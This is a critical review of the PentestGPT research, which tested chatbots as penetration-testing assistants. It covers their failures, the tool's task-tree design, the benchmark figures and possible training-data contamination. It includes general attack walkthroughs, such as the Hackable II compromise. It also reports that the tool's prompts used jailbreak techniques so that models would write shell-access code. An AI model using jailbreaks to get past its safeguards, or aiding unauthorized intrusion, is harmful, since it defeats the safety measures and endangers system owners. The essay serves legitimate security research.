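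Deng and colleagues attribute context loss mainly to the limited context window, since a single tool that searches a website for hidden folders can produce thousands of tokens. They also observe that a model may focus on recent text even when the whole conversation still fits. Their failure table does not separate these two causes, although a larger window solves only the first.

Later evidence shows that the second problem is real. In 2026, Deng and colleagues gave three newer models 50 penetration-testing instructions and filled their context windows with realistic tool output. The models followed 94% of the instructions correctly when the window was 40% full, 78% at 60% full and 61% at 80% full. Of the errors past the 40% mark, 42% came from ignoring relevant information that was still in the window. These models had windows of 128,000 tokens or more, so the result doesn't show how often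 GPT-4 made the same errors in 2023.

### Stuck on the latest finding

Unlike experienced testers, the models tended to pursue the most recent finding, and seldom moved to another service until they had nothing left to suggest for the current one. Deng and colleagues call this a depth-first search. Combined with context loss, it could leave a session stuck, because by the time a model moved on from one service, it no longer used earlier findings about the others.

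The VulnHub machine Hackable II is an example of this problem. It has a file-transfer service that accepts uploads from anyone, and a website that displays the same files. To break in, a tester has to use both, uploading a program through the file-transfer service and starting it through the website. GPT-4 began with the file-transfer service and correctly found that it allowed uploads. It also examined the website but did not connect the two, so the attack remained incomplete.

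The models also suggested many standard attacks that were not part of the solution, which the researchers counted by comparing each trial with the walkthrough. Brute force, the automated guessing of passwords, was by far the most common, with 235 suggestions, followed by known vulnerabilities with 81, SQL injection with 51 and command injection with 37. GPT-4 suggested brute force most often, with 92 suggestions in 65 trials, compared with 75 for GPT-3.5 and 68 for Bard. In the printed session, it mentions brute force as an option for the remote-login service as soon as it receives the first scan.

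Deng and colleagues suspect that the models picked up the habit from reports of real break-ins, many of which involved guessed or cracked passwords. If so, the advice may be less foolish on a company network than on a practice machine, whose designer usually intends a cleverer route. A walkthrough is also a harsh standard, because it leaves out the dead ends its author explored. The researchers acknowledge that human testers also often try known vulnerabilities and injection attacks first, but they don't excuse brute force, which they consider ineffective.

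### What changed between the versions

GPT-4 completed 87 sub-tasks according to the August 2023 version of the paper and 95 according to the conference version. The number rose from 52 to 55 on the easy machines, from 27 to 30 on the medium ones and from 8 to 10 on the hard ones. The five machines that GPT-4 solved stayed the same, as did every total for GPT-3.5 and Bard. Deng and colleagues do not explain the change. The conference version contains both results, because its chart comparing GPT-4 with PentestGPT still uses the old figures.

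The difference between 48% and 52% of sub-tasks completed is small compared with GPT-4's lead over other models such as Bard, which completed 27%. It matters more for PentestGPT, because the tool's reported improvement depends on which GPT-4 figure is the baseline.

In 2023, Deng and colleagues reported that each model had completed all nine port-scanning sub-tasks. The conference version has 12 such sub-tasks, of which each model completed nine, so the completion rate fell from 100% to 75%. The benchmark still has 182 sub-tasks, so the extra three must have come from other categories. They may be scans of an internal network that a tester can run only after breaking in, which would explain why all three models missed them. Or the researchers may have changed the total without recounting the successes.

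Other categories seem to have changed only their names. "Directory exploitation" in the first version and "file enumeration" in the conference version both have 11 sub-tasks, of which the models completed one, seven and one. "General privilege escalation" and "configuration enumeration" both have eight sub-tasks, of which the models completed two, four and three. The first version's largest category, "general tool usage" with 25 sub-tasks, is not in the conference version. The scores for single categories are therefore much less reliable than the overall ranking of the models, and small differences between categories mean little.

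### Had the models seen the machines before?

Walkthroughs in a model's training data could have inflated all of these scores. To guard against this, Deng and colleagues asked the models whether they had information about the machines. They also included machines released after 2021, since OpenAI's training data mostly ended in September 2021.

The first check is weak, because a chatbot's description of its own knowledge is unreliable, as the Airbus sessions had shown.

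The second precaution is uncertain too. Deng and colleagues write in the 2023 version that the benchmark includes machines from after 2021, and in later versions that all its machines are from after 2021. But they date the forum page for Carrier, the HackTheBox machine they use to show how PentestGPT works, to September 2018. The GPT-4 session printed in the paper, which they say came from a benchmark machine, shows the same open services and software versions as Carrier. So at least one machine in the benchmark was probably old enough for GPT-4 to have read about it.

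In 2026, Deng and colleagues acknowledged that public walkthroughs may inflate results on this benchmark. The 2023 models failed on most of the machines despite this possible advantage, which makes their low scores stronger evidence of their limits.

### How neutral was the relay?

The testers were supposed to add nothing of their own, but the rules left them several decisions. For example, before correcting an outdated command, a tester had to judge whether it would once have worked. These corrections were fair to models with dated training data, but they also removed some errors that a program running the commands would have returned to the model. The researchers don't report how many commands the testers corrected, so the 55 cases of wrong commands in the failure table may be an undercount.

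Testers had more freedom when they used graphical programs. The researchers asked the models to avoid these programs, but some, such as the web-testing program Burp Suite, were hard to replace. After each operation, the tester described every step and result to the model, and repeated a step if the model's reply contained an objection to it. A model could therefore get credit for an operation it had described only roughly.

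Describing images involved a similar choice. An expert summarising a web page will naturally mention details that look like weaknesses and leave out the decoration. Three certified testers had solved the machines beforehand to write the walkthroughs. The researchers do not say whether these testers also served as relays, but anyone who knew the solution would have found it hard to write a summary without giving hints.

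The testers also decided when a session had reached a deadlock. One person might stop after the third useless suggestion, while another might continue and see the model recover. The testers knew which model they were using, since they typed into the ChatGPT and Bard websites themselves.

The scanner ban and the order to run even faulty commands put the models at a disadvantage. The testers' help may have partly offset this, but the published results don't show by how much.

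The ranking of the three models is more reliable than their absolute scores, because the same rules applied to all three. Happe and Cito warn that any tool that depends on a human operator adds the operator's randomness to the model's own. Five repetitions show how much the results vary only if the researchers publish the result of each one. Different testers would have had to repeat the same trials to separate the operator's variation from the model's, and Deng and colleagues report no such comparison.

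## How PentestGPT divides the work

The chatbots in the 13-machine experiment forgot earlier findings, focused on the latest one and wrote faulty commands. To deal with these problems, Deng and colleagues borrowed the way penetration-testing teams organise themselves. A team leader plans the test and hands out one job at a time. A tester does the job and reports back without having to follow the rest of the test, and the leader decides what comes next.

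PentestGPT imitates such a team by holding three separate conversations with a language model, which the paper calls modules. The Reasoning Module keeps the overall plan, the Generation Module turns one sub-task at a time into instructions, and the Parsing Module condenses the results. None of the modules can act on the target directly, so a person carried out every action, running the suggested commands on a test machine and pasting the output back into PentestGPT.

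### The Pentesting Task Tree

The Reasoning Module stores the plan as a Pentesting Task Tree, a written outline of what the tester has tried, the results and what remains to do. The idea comes from attack trees, diagrams that security specialists use to map the possible ways to attack a system.

Formally, the tree is a set of nodes plus a function that gives each node its attributes. Every node has a unique identifier. One node, the root, has no parent, and every other node has exactly one parent and any number of children. A node without children is a leaf. An attribute is a name paired with a value, such as "status" and "to do", and different nodes can have different attributes.

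The model reads and writes the tree as an indented list in plain language. For the library server from the earlier example, the list might look like this halfway through the test:

- 1 Scan the ports (done): found a file-transfer service and a web server
- 2 Test the file-transfer service (in progress)
  - 2.1 Log in without a password (worked)
  - 2.2 Look through the backup files (to do)
- 3 Test the booking page (in progress)
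  - 3.1 List its pages (done)
  - 3.2 Check the login form for injection flaws (to do)

This list takes up roughly a hundred tokens, a little over 1% of GPT-4's standard context window, while the tool output behind it could run to thousands. The model writes the tree out again as results come in, so an early finding, such as the open file service, keeps reappearing in the newest part of the conversation. This helps against context loss, but a detail the model leaves out of the tree, such as an odd file name, can still get lost.

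Each node has only one parent, so the tree has no place for a link between branches. Suppose the backup files contain a password. Trying it on the server's login depends on that finding from branch 2, but it isn't part of testing the file service. The model has to infer the connection from the whole list.

PentestGPT sometimes connected findings that GPT-4 alone did not. Deng and colleagues print a complete tree for one such case, the machine Hackable II, where PentestGPT connected the file-transfer service with the website. It later used a username it had found on the system to get into that user's account.

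### How the tree changes

After each result, the Reasoning Module goes through four steps:

1. The model revises the tree to include the new result. At the start of a test, it builds the first tree from the user's description of the target.
2. A check confirms that only leaves have changed. If the model has altered anything else, it has to correct the tree.
3. The model lists the open tasks.
4. The model judges which task is most likely to lead to a successful break-in and passes it to the Generation Module.

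The last two steps are supposed to keep the model from fixating on its latest finding. An untested service stays on the list even if it hasn't come up for an hour.

The check guards against hallucination. A single action, such as a login attempt, should affect only the lowest-level entry it concerns, so if a finished port scan disappears from the tree, the update contains an error. Taken literally, though, the rule is too strict. Once the tester has finished with the booking page, the model needs to mark entry 3 as done, although entry 3 is not a leaf. A password from the backup files may also require a new entry directly under the root. Deng and colleagues don't explain how the check treats such changes.

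PentestGPT may not have enforced the check. The paper describes a set of prompts for each of the four steps, so the check was probably another prompt asking the model to check its own output. Nakano, Feyyazi and colleagues (2025) report in *Guided Reasoning in LLM-Driven Penetration Testing Using Structured Attack Trees* that PentestGPT has no function that performs it. A short program could do the check by comparing the old tree with the new one, if both were in a fixed format.

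Nakano and colleagues built a tool in which ordinary code keeps the tree. It contains 30 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The code records the status and findings of each task, and the model can choose only from the follow-up tasks that the tree allows. They compared this tool with PentestGPT on ten HackTheBox machines with a total of 103 sub-tasks:

| Model | Sub-tasks completed with PentestGPT | Sub-tasks completed with the fixed tree |
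|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.7% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 16.5% | 72.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 13.5% | 71.8% |

With GPT-4, the difference is three sub-tasks. The weaker models failed with PentestGPT largely because they couldn't keep their Pentesting Task Tree up to date. On one machine, Gemini 1.5 received a valid port scan, wrote a new tree from scratch and requested the same scan again.

Even GPT-4 needed many more queries with PentestGPT, partly because it had to keep rewriting the tree. The counts for the ten machines add up to 1,334 queries with PentestGPT and 530 with the fixed tree, or about two and a half times as many. (The paper's summary claims a threefold difference, which these counts don't support.)

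The comparison does not isolate the benefit of keeping the tree in code, because the fixed tree also gave the models a list of sensible next steps. That list probably helped the weaker models a great deal, but the model can't use a technique that isn't on it.

### One round on Carrier

Deng and colleagues illustrate the cycle with Carrier, a HackTheBox machine of medium difficulty. At the start of the round, the tree lists ports 21, 22 and 80 as open, which are normally used for file transfer, remote login and web pages. The only unfinished leaf is a scan to identify the services behind the ports. The Reasoning Module passes this task to the Generation Module, which writes the command. The tester then runs it and returns the result.

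The model adds the result to the tree and finds two possible tasks: scanning the web server, or checking the remote-login service for known vulnerabilities. It chooses the web server because web services are often more vulnerable. The Generation Module turns this choice into detailed steps for using the web scanner Nikto, and the next round begins when the tester returns the output.

Neither task concerns port 21, although the tree lists it as open. The model may have ignored the port because it seemed to be behind a firewall in the GPT-4 session printed in the paper.

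The example makes the procedure clear, but it is weak evidence that the tree helps, because GPT-4 made the same choices without one in the printed session. This early in a test, the model has only one or two scans to keep track of. The tree should matter much later, for instance when the website has offered no way in and nobody has mentioned the remote-login service for twenty messages.

### From a sub-task to a command

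The Generation Module starts a fresh conversation for each new sub-task so that output from other parts of the test doesn't interfere. The model first expands the sub-task into detailed steps, taking into account the tools the tester has. It then writes an exact command for each step or, for a graphical program, describes what the tester should do on the screen. Deng and colleagues have the model write out these intermediate steps before its answer, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting, to reduce wrong commands and invented tools.

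Deng and colleagues are too optimistic when they write that the two stages effectively prevent instructions that wouldn't work in practice. A model can invent a tool option as easily when planning a step as when writing the command, and PentestGPT has no program that checks the command against the tool's manual. Elsewhere in the paper, they acknowledge that hallucination can still lead to errors. For PentestGPT v2, the successor they presented in 2026, they wrote formal descriptions of 38 tools and their permitted settings so that a program can catch invalid input before a command runs.

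Starting a fresh conversation keeps out distractions, but it also leaves out all information from earlier conversations, including details the model may need. If the sub-task is to log in to the library server, for example, the Reasoning Module has to include the password.

The project's design document describes a slightly different division of work, in which the reasoning conversation proposes both the next task and an exact command. The generation conversation then verifies the proposal and writes the final command for the user. This adds a check on each command, although a second conversation with the same model may well repeat the first one's mistakes.

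### Condensing the results

The Parsing Module shortens text before it reaches the Reasoning Module. It handles the user's remarks, the output of security tools, raw web pages and source code. The user has to select the type, because PentestGPT has different prompts for each. For source code, it uses GPT-4's code interpreter, a ChatGPT feature that can run programs.

Deng and colleagues added this module because tool output is long and full of irrelevant detail, which takes a lot of computation to process, and because inexperienced users may not recognise the important lines. They also considered extracting information with hand-written rules, but the output varies so much that writing them would have taken too much work.

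A summary can leave out something that becomes important later. The old file service on the library's server might be one line among hundreds, and the model could drop it before anyone knows it offers a way in. When the researchers tested PentestGPT without the Parsing Module, its results were only slightly worse, so the module seems to have been the least important of the three.

### Active feedback

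Users can question or correct the plan through a feature called active feedback. PentestGPT copies the Reasoning Module's context, including the task tree, into a new conversation, where the user might ask why one task ranks above another. This keeps the discussion out of the original conversation. The plan changes only if the user explicitly tells the model to update it.

In PentestGPT's design document, a message the user sent to discuss something went through the Parsing Module to the Reasoning Module, which then updated the tree. This arrangement was riskier because a casual question could have changed the plan by accident.

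Active feedback makes PentestGPT more useful to a working tester, but it complicates experiments because a tester who corrects the plan is no longer acting as a human relay. For example, a tester who tells the model to stop guessing passwords and look at the website has made a decision for it, much as the Airbus testers did with ChatGPT.

### Longer context windows and vector databases

Deng and colleagues doubted that even a 32,000-token context window, a simpler remedy for context loss, would be enough for a whole test. If each tool output were 3,000 tokens long, GPT-4's larger window would have room for ten and its standard window for two. A longer window also would not stop a model from concentrating on recent text.

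Limited context space was already a smaller problem in 2023 than this suggests. The researchers explain that PentestGPT did nearly as well without the Parsing Module because the 32,000-token window was generally large enough for the output. In 2026, Deng and colleagues described PentestGPT's summaries as a workaround for the small context windows of the time.

The concern that models rely too heavily on recent text has held up better, because newer models still overlook earlier information as their context windows fill. PentestGPT v2 therefore starts compressing less relevant material when the window is 40% full and removes older material more aggressively beyond 70%.

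Deng and colleagues also considered storing all tool output in a vector database, which converts pieces of text into lists of numbers, with similar texts receiving similar numbers. PentestGPT could then have retrieved whatever seemed closest to the current question. But they found that many outputs were nearly alike and got mixed up during retrieval. This is plausible, because two scans of the same server may differ only in one open port, and that port may be what the tester needs to know about. They published no measurements, however, and left combining PentestGPT with a vector database to future research.

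PentestGPT v2 uses retrieval for reference material, such as tool manuals and descriptions of known vulnerabilities. For findings from the current test, Deng and colleagues used a database with separate entries for machines, services, credentials, open sessions and vulnerabilities. A program can then look up every known password without searching for similar text. They also replaced the written task tree with one that code maintains, to prevent the model from corrupting it.

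Better memory may not be what such a tool needs most. Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026), in *Big Enough to Break Out*, ran PentestGPT's original design with Kimi K2.5, a newer model that anyone can download, and a person who only carried out its instructions. In the three trials they examined where the model got stuck, it kept trying variations of a tactic that wasn't working. Only one showed context loss, and even that trial ended because the model mistook a web address it had found inside a program for a location in the computer's memory, and spent the rest of the trial following that error.

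Lovelace and colleagues also gave PentestGPT an extra record of confirmed findings and dead ends. The model solved the practice machine in an average of 2.4 rounds with or without this record, but its reasoning time per round was 287 seconds with the record and 99 without it. Two or three rounds is a weak test of memory because there is little earlier information to lose. The stuck trials are more informative, although there were only three. In each, the model did not use information it already had that could have taken it further.

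The task tree doesn't seem to have stopped the model from staying with one approach for too long either. In a later comparison on the 13 benchmark machines, Deng and colleagues found that PentestGPT explored an average of 3.2 branches per machine and went 12.4 steps deep before switching. PentestGPT v2, which estimates how difficult each branch is and abandons hopeless ones, explored 7.8 branches and switched after 5.1 steps. They did not report these figures for a model without a tree, so the original tree may have been an improvement on a plain chatbot.

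### From a ChatGPT session to an installable tool

PentestGPT's GitHub page dates from 27 February 2023, two weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4, according to the open-source software catalogue Ecosyste.ms. In an early version of the instructions, Deng and colleagues told users they needed a paid ChatGPT subscription. PentestGPT relied on GPT-4, which OpenAI did not yet offer to the general public through its API, the interface that lets other programs use a model.

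Users therefore connected PentestGPT to their own ChatGPT session so that it could send prompts through their account. They logged in with a browser, copied the cookie that identified them to the website, and pasted it into PentestGPT's settings.

An update on 30 May 2023 made PentestGPT easier to install. By then, users could connect it to either a ChatGPT session, using a cookie, or the API. The instructions recommended the API because the cookie method was very unstable. They also listed GPT-3.5 among the recommended settings, but with a warning that it failed at simple tasks.

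The user controlled the program with a few typed commands. "Next" let the user enter a result and receive the next step, "todo" showed the open tasks, and "discuss" started a conversation about the test. "More" gave a fuller explanation of the current step and opened a separate conversation about it, where the user could also ask the model to brainstorm solutions.

On 20 July, Deng and colleagues added support for models that run on the user's own computer. The poor results with Llama 3 8B in 2025 suggest that small local models did not suit PentestGPT's design well. When the paper appeared in August, the tool had 1,700 lines of code and 740 prompts.

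The paper presents PentestGPT as a response to the experiment with the three chatbots, but the researchers probably developed the tool while running the experiment. In the tool's early instructions, they already gave GPT-4's loss of context as the reason for building it and mentioned a paper in progress. According to Deng and colleagues, GitHub users gave PentestGPT more than 6,500 stars in 12 months. Stars work like bookmarks, so they measure interest rather than use. The paper also won a Distinguished Artifact Award, a prize for published research materials such as code, at the 2024 USENIX Security conference.

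### Why a person ran the commands

In spring 2023, some developers were using a program called AutoGPT to let GPT-4 pursue goals on its own. According to PentestGPT's instructions, Deng and colleagues made their tool interactive instead because AutoGPT was not designed for penetration testing and might do something harmful. They still aimed for full automation, and describe PentestGPT as one part of a planned system called Malism, which would eventually carry out penetration tests by itself.

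The researchers also wanted a person involved because the model could make mistakes in its plan. An experienced tester can refuse to run a command that might crash the server or reach a computer outside the agreed target. But they designed the Parsing Module partly for inexperienced users, and someone who needs help to read a port scan is unlikely to recognise a dangerous command.

In 2023, PentestGPT's three modules automated only the planning and the advice, although the title of the August 2023 paper calls the tool "automatic" and the PentestGPT website now describes the modules as carrying out attacks autonomously. Deng and colleagues have since released a version that runs tools without human intervention, using the coding agents Claude Code or Codex. They still offer the original design as "pentestgpt-legacy", in which the user directs the session with the 2023 commands.

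## What PentestGPT's results show

Deng and colleagues tested PentestGPT on the same 13 practice machines they had used for the plain chatbots. With GPT-4, the tool solved six of the seven easy machines, two of the four medium ones and neither of the hard ones. GPT-4 alone had solved four easy machines and one medium one. The researchers also ran PentestGPT with GPT-3.5 but could not run it with Bard because they had no access to Bard's API.

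| System | Easy (7 machines, 77 sub-tasks) | Medium (4 machines, 71 sub-tasks) | Hard (2 machines, 34 sub-tasks) | All (13 machines, 182 sub-tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 1 machine, 24 sub-tasks | 0 machines, 13 sub-tasks | 0 machines, 5 sub-tasks | 1 machine, 42 sub-tasks (23%) |
| PentestGPT with GPT-3.5 | 2 machines, 31 sub-tasks | 0 machines, 14 sub-tasks | 0 machines, 5 sub-tasks | 2 machines, 50 sub-tasks (27%) |
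| GPT-4 alone (August 2023 figures) | 4 machines, 52 sub-tasks | 1 machine, 27 sub-tasks | 0 machines, 8 sub-tasks | 5 machines, 87 sub-tasks (48%) |
| GPT-4 alone (conference figures) | 4 machines, 55 sub-tasks | 1 machine, 30 sub-tasks | 0 machines, 10 sub-tasks | 5 machines, 95 sub-tasks (52%) |
| PentestGPT with GPT-4 | 6 machines, 69 sub-tasks | 2 machines, 57 sub-tasks | 0 machines, 12 sub-tasks | 8 machines, 138 sub-tasks (76%) |

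### How large the improvement was

The best-known figure for PentestGPT is a 228.6% increase in completed sub-tasks over GPT-3.5, from 42 to 138. But PentestGPT was running on GPT-4, while GPT-3.5 was used on its own, so the increase reflects a better model as well as the tool. Even without the tool, GPT-4 completed more than twice as many sub-tasks as GPT-3.5.

A fairer comparison is between PentestGPT running GPT-4 and GPT-4 alone. Deng and colleagues report that PentestGPT completed 138 sub-tasks and GPT-4 completed 87, an increase of 58.6%. The conference version repeats this percentage but gives GPT-4's count as 95, which makes the increase 45%. Their claim that PentestGPT completed 111% more sub-tasks than GPT-4 on the medium machines has the same problem, and the figure is 90% with the later baseline.

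With GPT-3.5, PentestGPT completed 50 sub-tasks instead of 42 (a 19% increase). Seven of the eight extra sub-tasks were on easy machines. The researchers attribute the limited improvement to GPT-3.5's weaker knowledge of penetration testing. Nakano and colleagues later saw something similar with other weak models, which couldn't keep the task tree in order. PentestGPT seems to have helped mainly when the model was already fairly capable.

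With GPT-4, PentestGPT completed 43 more sub-tasks than the later baseline, 27 of them on medium machines. On hard machines it gained only two to four sub-tasks. Deng and colleagues explain that hard machines may require a tester to modify existing tools or scripts, and that PentestGPT's design does not add to the model's knowledge of vulnerabilities.

PentestGPT's website gives a third set of task completion rates: 35% for GPT-3.5, 47% for GPT-4 and 80% for PentestGPT. The GPT-4 figure is close to the 47.8% of August 2023, but the other two match neither version of the paper. The website still lists PentestGPT's improvement as 228.6%, although an increase from 35% to 80% is 128.6%. Eighty is 228.6% *of* 35, so somebody may have chosen the percentages to fit the well-known figure and confused a ratio with an increase.

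Even the 45% may not be entirely due to the three modules. The testers used plain GPT-4 through the ChatGPT website, while PentestGPT used the API and, by the researchers' account, a 32,000-token context window. The paper doesn't make clear whether ChatGPT's window was smaller. If it was, PentestGPT had more room for earlier findings regardless of its design. PentestGPT's prompts also included jailbreak techniques, because some models resisted writing material such as code that gives a tester command-line access. The researchers don't report how often plain GPT-4 refused. They also don't say whether the testers used active feedback, which would have let them correct the plan.

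### What happened on Hackable II

PentestGPT's advantage is clearest on Hackable II, where it connected the file-transfer service with the website and GPT-4 alone did not. The task tree that Deng and colleagues print for this machine has 19 numbered operations.

PentestGPT began with a port scan and then searched the website, where it found a hidden directory of files. Three further checks of the website found nothing useful. It then tried and failed to guess a password for the remote-login service, and only after that tried logging in to the file-transfer service without a password. This worked, and the service accepted uploads. In the eighth operation, PentestGPT found that an uploaded file had appeared on the website. It then had the tester upload a program and start it from the website, which gave the tester control of the limited account that runs the web server.

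The second half of the attack also depended on an earlier finding. While looking through the system's settings, PentestGPT found a user called "shrek". It couldn't read that user's files, and two other ideas failed. Then it found a script containing a scrambled password, cracked the password and tried it with the name "shrek", which it had found several operations earlier. That account could run one program with administrator rights, and PentestGPT used this to gain full control.

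Seven of the 19 operations produced nothing useful, which is not many for a penetration test, but the order of the operations is less impressive. Trying a login without a password takes seconds, and an experienced tester would normally do it before guessing passwords. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that PentestGPT, like the plain models, always tried to guess passwords for the remote-login service and prioritized this over scanning for vulnerabilities.

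The example fits the researchers' explanation well. The hidden directory was still on the list when the upload succeeded, so the model didn't have to remember it from an old message. But they chose this machine to illustrate a difference, and they don't say how many of the five attempts on it went this way. A plain GPT-4 session might also have made the connection in another attempt.

Deng and colleagues give three main causes for the failed attempts, none of which better note-taking would have fixed. The model couldn't interpret images. It also missed subtle cues. For instance, it could collect people's names from a website but did not suggest, as a human tester might, turning them into a list of likely passwords. Finally, it struggled to write detailed exploit code within a few tries, especially code at the level of machine instructions.

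### Removing one module at a time

Deng and colleagues ran an ablation study to find out which parts of PentestGPT mattered. They tested three versions on the benchmark, all using GPT-4 and each with one module switched off.

| Version | Machines solved | Sub-tasks completed | Share of the full tool's sub-tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PentestGPT | 8 | 138 | 100% |
| Without the Parsing Module | 6 | 115 | 83% |
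| Without the Generation Module | 5 | 100 | 72% |
| Without the Reasoning Module | 4 | 74 | 54% |
| GPT-4 alone | 5 | 87 or 95 | 63% or 69% |

Removing the Parsing Module, which condenses tool output, reduced performance the least. The researchers call the drop slight, which somewhat understates a loss of two machines out of eight. Even without the module, PentestGPT comfortably beat plain GPT-4.

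The version without the Reasoning Module, and so without the task tree, did worse than GPT-4 with no tool at all. The missing tree can't explain this, because plain GPT-4 had no task tree either. Deng and colleagues attribute the poor result to the Generation Module, which kept expanding tasks into long lists of steps. Its prompts weren't written for use without a plan, and the extra text buried the information the model needed. Comparing this version with the full tool therefore probably exaggerates how much the tree's planning and memory help.

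The version without the Generation Module is a better guide because it kept the tree and the summaries, though the Reasoning Module also had to write the commands. This version solved the same number of machines as plain GPT-4 and completed 100 sub-tasks, only 5 to 13 more. That difference is small, given that the researchers' count for GPT-4 changed by eight between versions of the paper. They remark that without the Generation Module the procedure resembles ordinary use of a chatbot. If so, a written plan alone made little difference.

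The large gain appeared only when PentestGPT had both modules, plausibly because each simplifies the other's work. The Generation Module handles tool settings and error messages in a separate conversation, which keeps the Reasoning Module's conversation short. The Reasoning Module chooses the tasks, so the Generation Module can work on one at a time. If so, keeping irrelevant detail out of the model's memory mattered more than giving it a memory.

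The study doesn't show how much the Reasoning Module's two jobs, recording findings and choosing the next task, each contribute. The researchers could have measured this by testing a version that kept a plain list of findings but did not rank the tasks, but they didn't. They also don't report how much the results varied between runs.

### Ten active HackTheBox machines

Deng and colleagues also tried PentestGPT on ten machines from HackTheBox's active list, five easy and five medium. They made five attempts on each and counted an attempt as successful only if it captured the root flag, which requires administrator control. They reported the number of successful attempts for each machine, which the benchmark results do not include.

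| Machine | Difficulty | Successful attempts | API cost | HackTheBox users who had solved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sau | Easy | 5 of 5 | $15.20 | 4,798 |
| Pilgrimage | Easy | 3 of 5 | $12.60 | 5,474 |
| Topology | Easy | 0 of 5 | $8.30 | 4,500 |
| PC | Easy | 4 of 5 | $16.10 | 6,061 |
| MonitorsTwo | Easy | 3 of 5 | $9.20 | 8,684 |
| Authority | Medium | 0 of 5 | $11.50 | 1,209 |
| Sandworm | Medium | 0 of 5 | $10.20 | 2,106 |
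| Jupiter | Medium | 0 of 5 | $6.60 | 1,494 |
| Agile | Medium | 2 of 5 | $22.50 | 4,395 |
| OnlyForYou | Medium | 0 of 5 | $19.30 | 2,296 |

PentestGPT solved five machines in 17 successful attempts out of 50. The paper's count of solved machines is inconsistent, with four in the introduction, six in the table's total, and eight ("three easy and five medium") in the text of the August 2023 version. The later text lists four easy machines and one medium, which matches the table's individual rows, so five is almost certainly correct.

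PentestGPT succeeded in 60% of its attempts on the easy machines and 8% of those on the medium ones. With one attempt at each of the ten machines, it would have solved 3.4 on average, compared with the five it solved with five attempts at each. It did best on the machines that the most human users had solved, solving five of the top six and none of the other four.

The API fees came to $131.50. Deng and colleagues give an average of $21.90 per target, which is the total divided by the mistaken count of six. The cost was $13.15 for each machine they tried, or $26.30 for each one they solved. In the first version of the paper, they described this as markedly cheaper than employing human testers. But PentestGPT still needed a person to run its commands, and the calculation leaves out that person's time, which would probably have cost far more than the API.

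The first version of the paper also placed PentestGPT in the top 1% of a HackTheBox community of more than 670,000 members. This ranking is less remarkable than it sounds, because only 8,684 members, or 1.3%, had solved MonitorsTwo, the most frequently solved of the ten machines. Anyone who had solved a few of these machines was therefore already far ahead of most of the community. Later versions of the paper omit the claim. PentestGPT's website instead advertises a global rank of 900, with no date or explanation of how the tool reached it.

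### A contest replayed two years later

For the conference version, Deng and colleagues added a test on picoMini, a jeopardy-style contest with 21 CTF challenges. PentestGPT again had five attempts at each challenge. It solved nine of them, and 26 of its 105 attempts succeeded.

| Category | Challenges solved | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Web | 3 of 3 | 8 of 15 |
| Cryptography | 4 of 6 | 14 of 30 |
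| Forensics | 1 of 2 | 3 of 10 |
| Binary exploitation | 1 of 6 | 1 of 30 |
| Reverse engineering | 0 of 4 | 0 of 20 |

PentestGPT succeeded once in 50 attempts in the two categories that deal with compiled programs, which fits the weakness with low-level code that the researchers saw on the practice machines. It solved none of the eight challenges worth more than 250 points. Penetration testers rarely need reverse engineering or exploit writing, though, so these failures matter less in their work than in the contest score.

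PentestGPT solved nine challenges worth a total of 1,400 points, which matches the score in the paper's results section. The introduction gives 1,500 out of a possible 4,200, but the listed challenges add up to 5,600. One uncounted solve can't explain the extra 100 points, because every unsolved challenge was worth at least 150. PentestGPT therefore earned 25% of the available points, not the 36% that the introduction implies.

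The average cost of $5.10 per attempt is also odd, because an attempt on a small puzzle would have cost almost twice as much as one on a whole HackTheBox machine, which averaged $2.63. The researchers may have meant the cost per challenge, with all five attempts included.

The researchers report that PentestGPT "ranked 24th out of 248 teams", but it did not compete in the contest. According to picoCTF's *picoMini by redpwn* (2021), the contest ran from 7 to 10 May 2021, almost two years before OpenAI released GPT-4. The researchers solved the challenges later, on a site that keeps them available for practice, and compared their score with the old scoreboard. The number of teams is correct, since ret2basic's *picoMini by redpwn* describes a human team that came 28th of 248. The researchers do not print the scores around 24th place or say whether they used 1,400 or 1,500 points to work out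 the rank.

The conditions also differed. The human teams had at most four days, while the researchers do not report how long PentestGPT took. A team could return to a puzzle as often as it liked, so allowing PentestGPT several attempts is not unreasonable. But its ranking depends heavily on those repeated attempts. With one attempt per challenge, its expected score would have been 720 points, about half of what it received.

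The strength of the other teams is also hard to judge. picoCTF described the challenges as moderate to advanced, and high-school students from leading teams had written them. Only teams of up to five US middle- and high-school students could win prizes, so many of the 248 teams were probably school teams. Finishing ahead of nine-tenths of them would be a respectable result for a chatbot of 2023, but it wouldn't show that PentestGPT could compete with professionals.

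### Could GPT-4 have read the solutions?

A more serious problem is that GPT-4 may have seen solutions to the picoMini challenges in training. Most of its training data ended in September 2021, four months after the contest, and players had published solutions within days. TJCSC's *Writeups*, a school computer security club's index, lists solutions dated 11 and 12 May for four of the challenges. *Writeups for picoMini by redpwn* (Hsu, 2021) explains two challenges that PentestGPT later solved, and prints both flags. A model that had memorised that page could have given the flags without solving the challenges.

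There is no direct evidence that GPT-4 did so. One of Hsu's two challenges is a login page whose code contains the password in Base64, which any model that can read code could easily find. PentestGPT solved it in all five attempts. The other is a damaged image file. Hsu repaired it by comparing its first bytes with those of an intact image, got a plain red picture, and found the flag hidden in one layer of the colour. PentestGPT solved this challenge three times, although the model could not see images. If it used Hsu's method, the tester must have read the flag off the screen.

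A published solution did not guarantee success. PentestGPT solved "notepad" in only one of five attempts and never solved "not-crypto", although TJCSC's members had explained both in May 2021. It also failed on "scrambled-bytes", for which Mao (2021) published a solution that June in *picoMini by redpwn 2021*. These failures don't rule out contamination, because a model may memorize some pages and not others. No one can sort the remaining challenges into seen and unseen ones, because other solutions were already online, according to Mao. A check with altered flags, of the kind Happe and Cito recommend, would have been more informative.

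For the 13 benchmark machines, Deng and colleagues relied on the same precautions as with the plain chatbots. Their rule was to use only machines from after 2021, but Carrier and Hackable II both seem too old. LetsPen Test (2021) published a walkthrough of Hackable II, *HACKABLE*, on 14 October 2021. This is slightly too late for most of GPT-4's training data, but the machine is older than the walkthrough and others may have described it sooner.

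Contamination casts more doubt on the 76% completion rate than on PentestGPT's improvement over plain GPT-4. Both setups used the same model, so both could have drawn on the same memorised walkthroughs, but only PentestGPT succeeded on Hackable II. PentestGPT might still have been better at retrieving a partly memorised solution, for example by repeatedly asking the model which task looked most promising.

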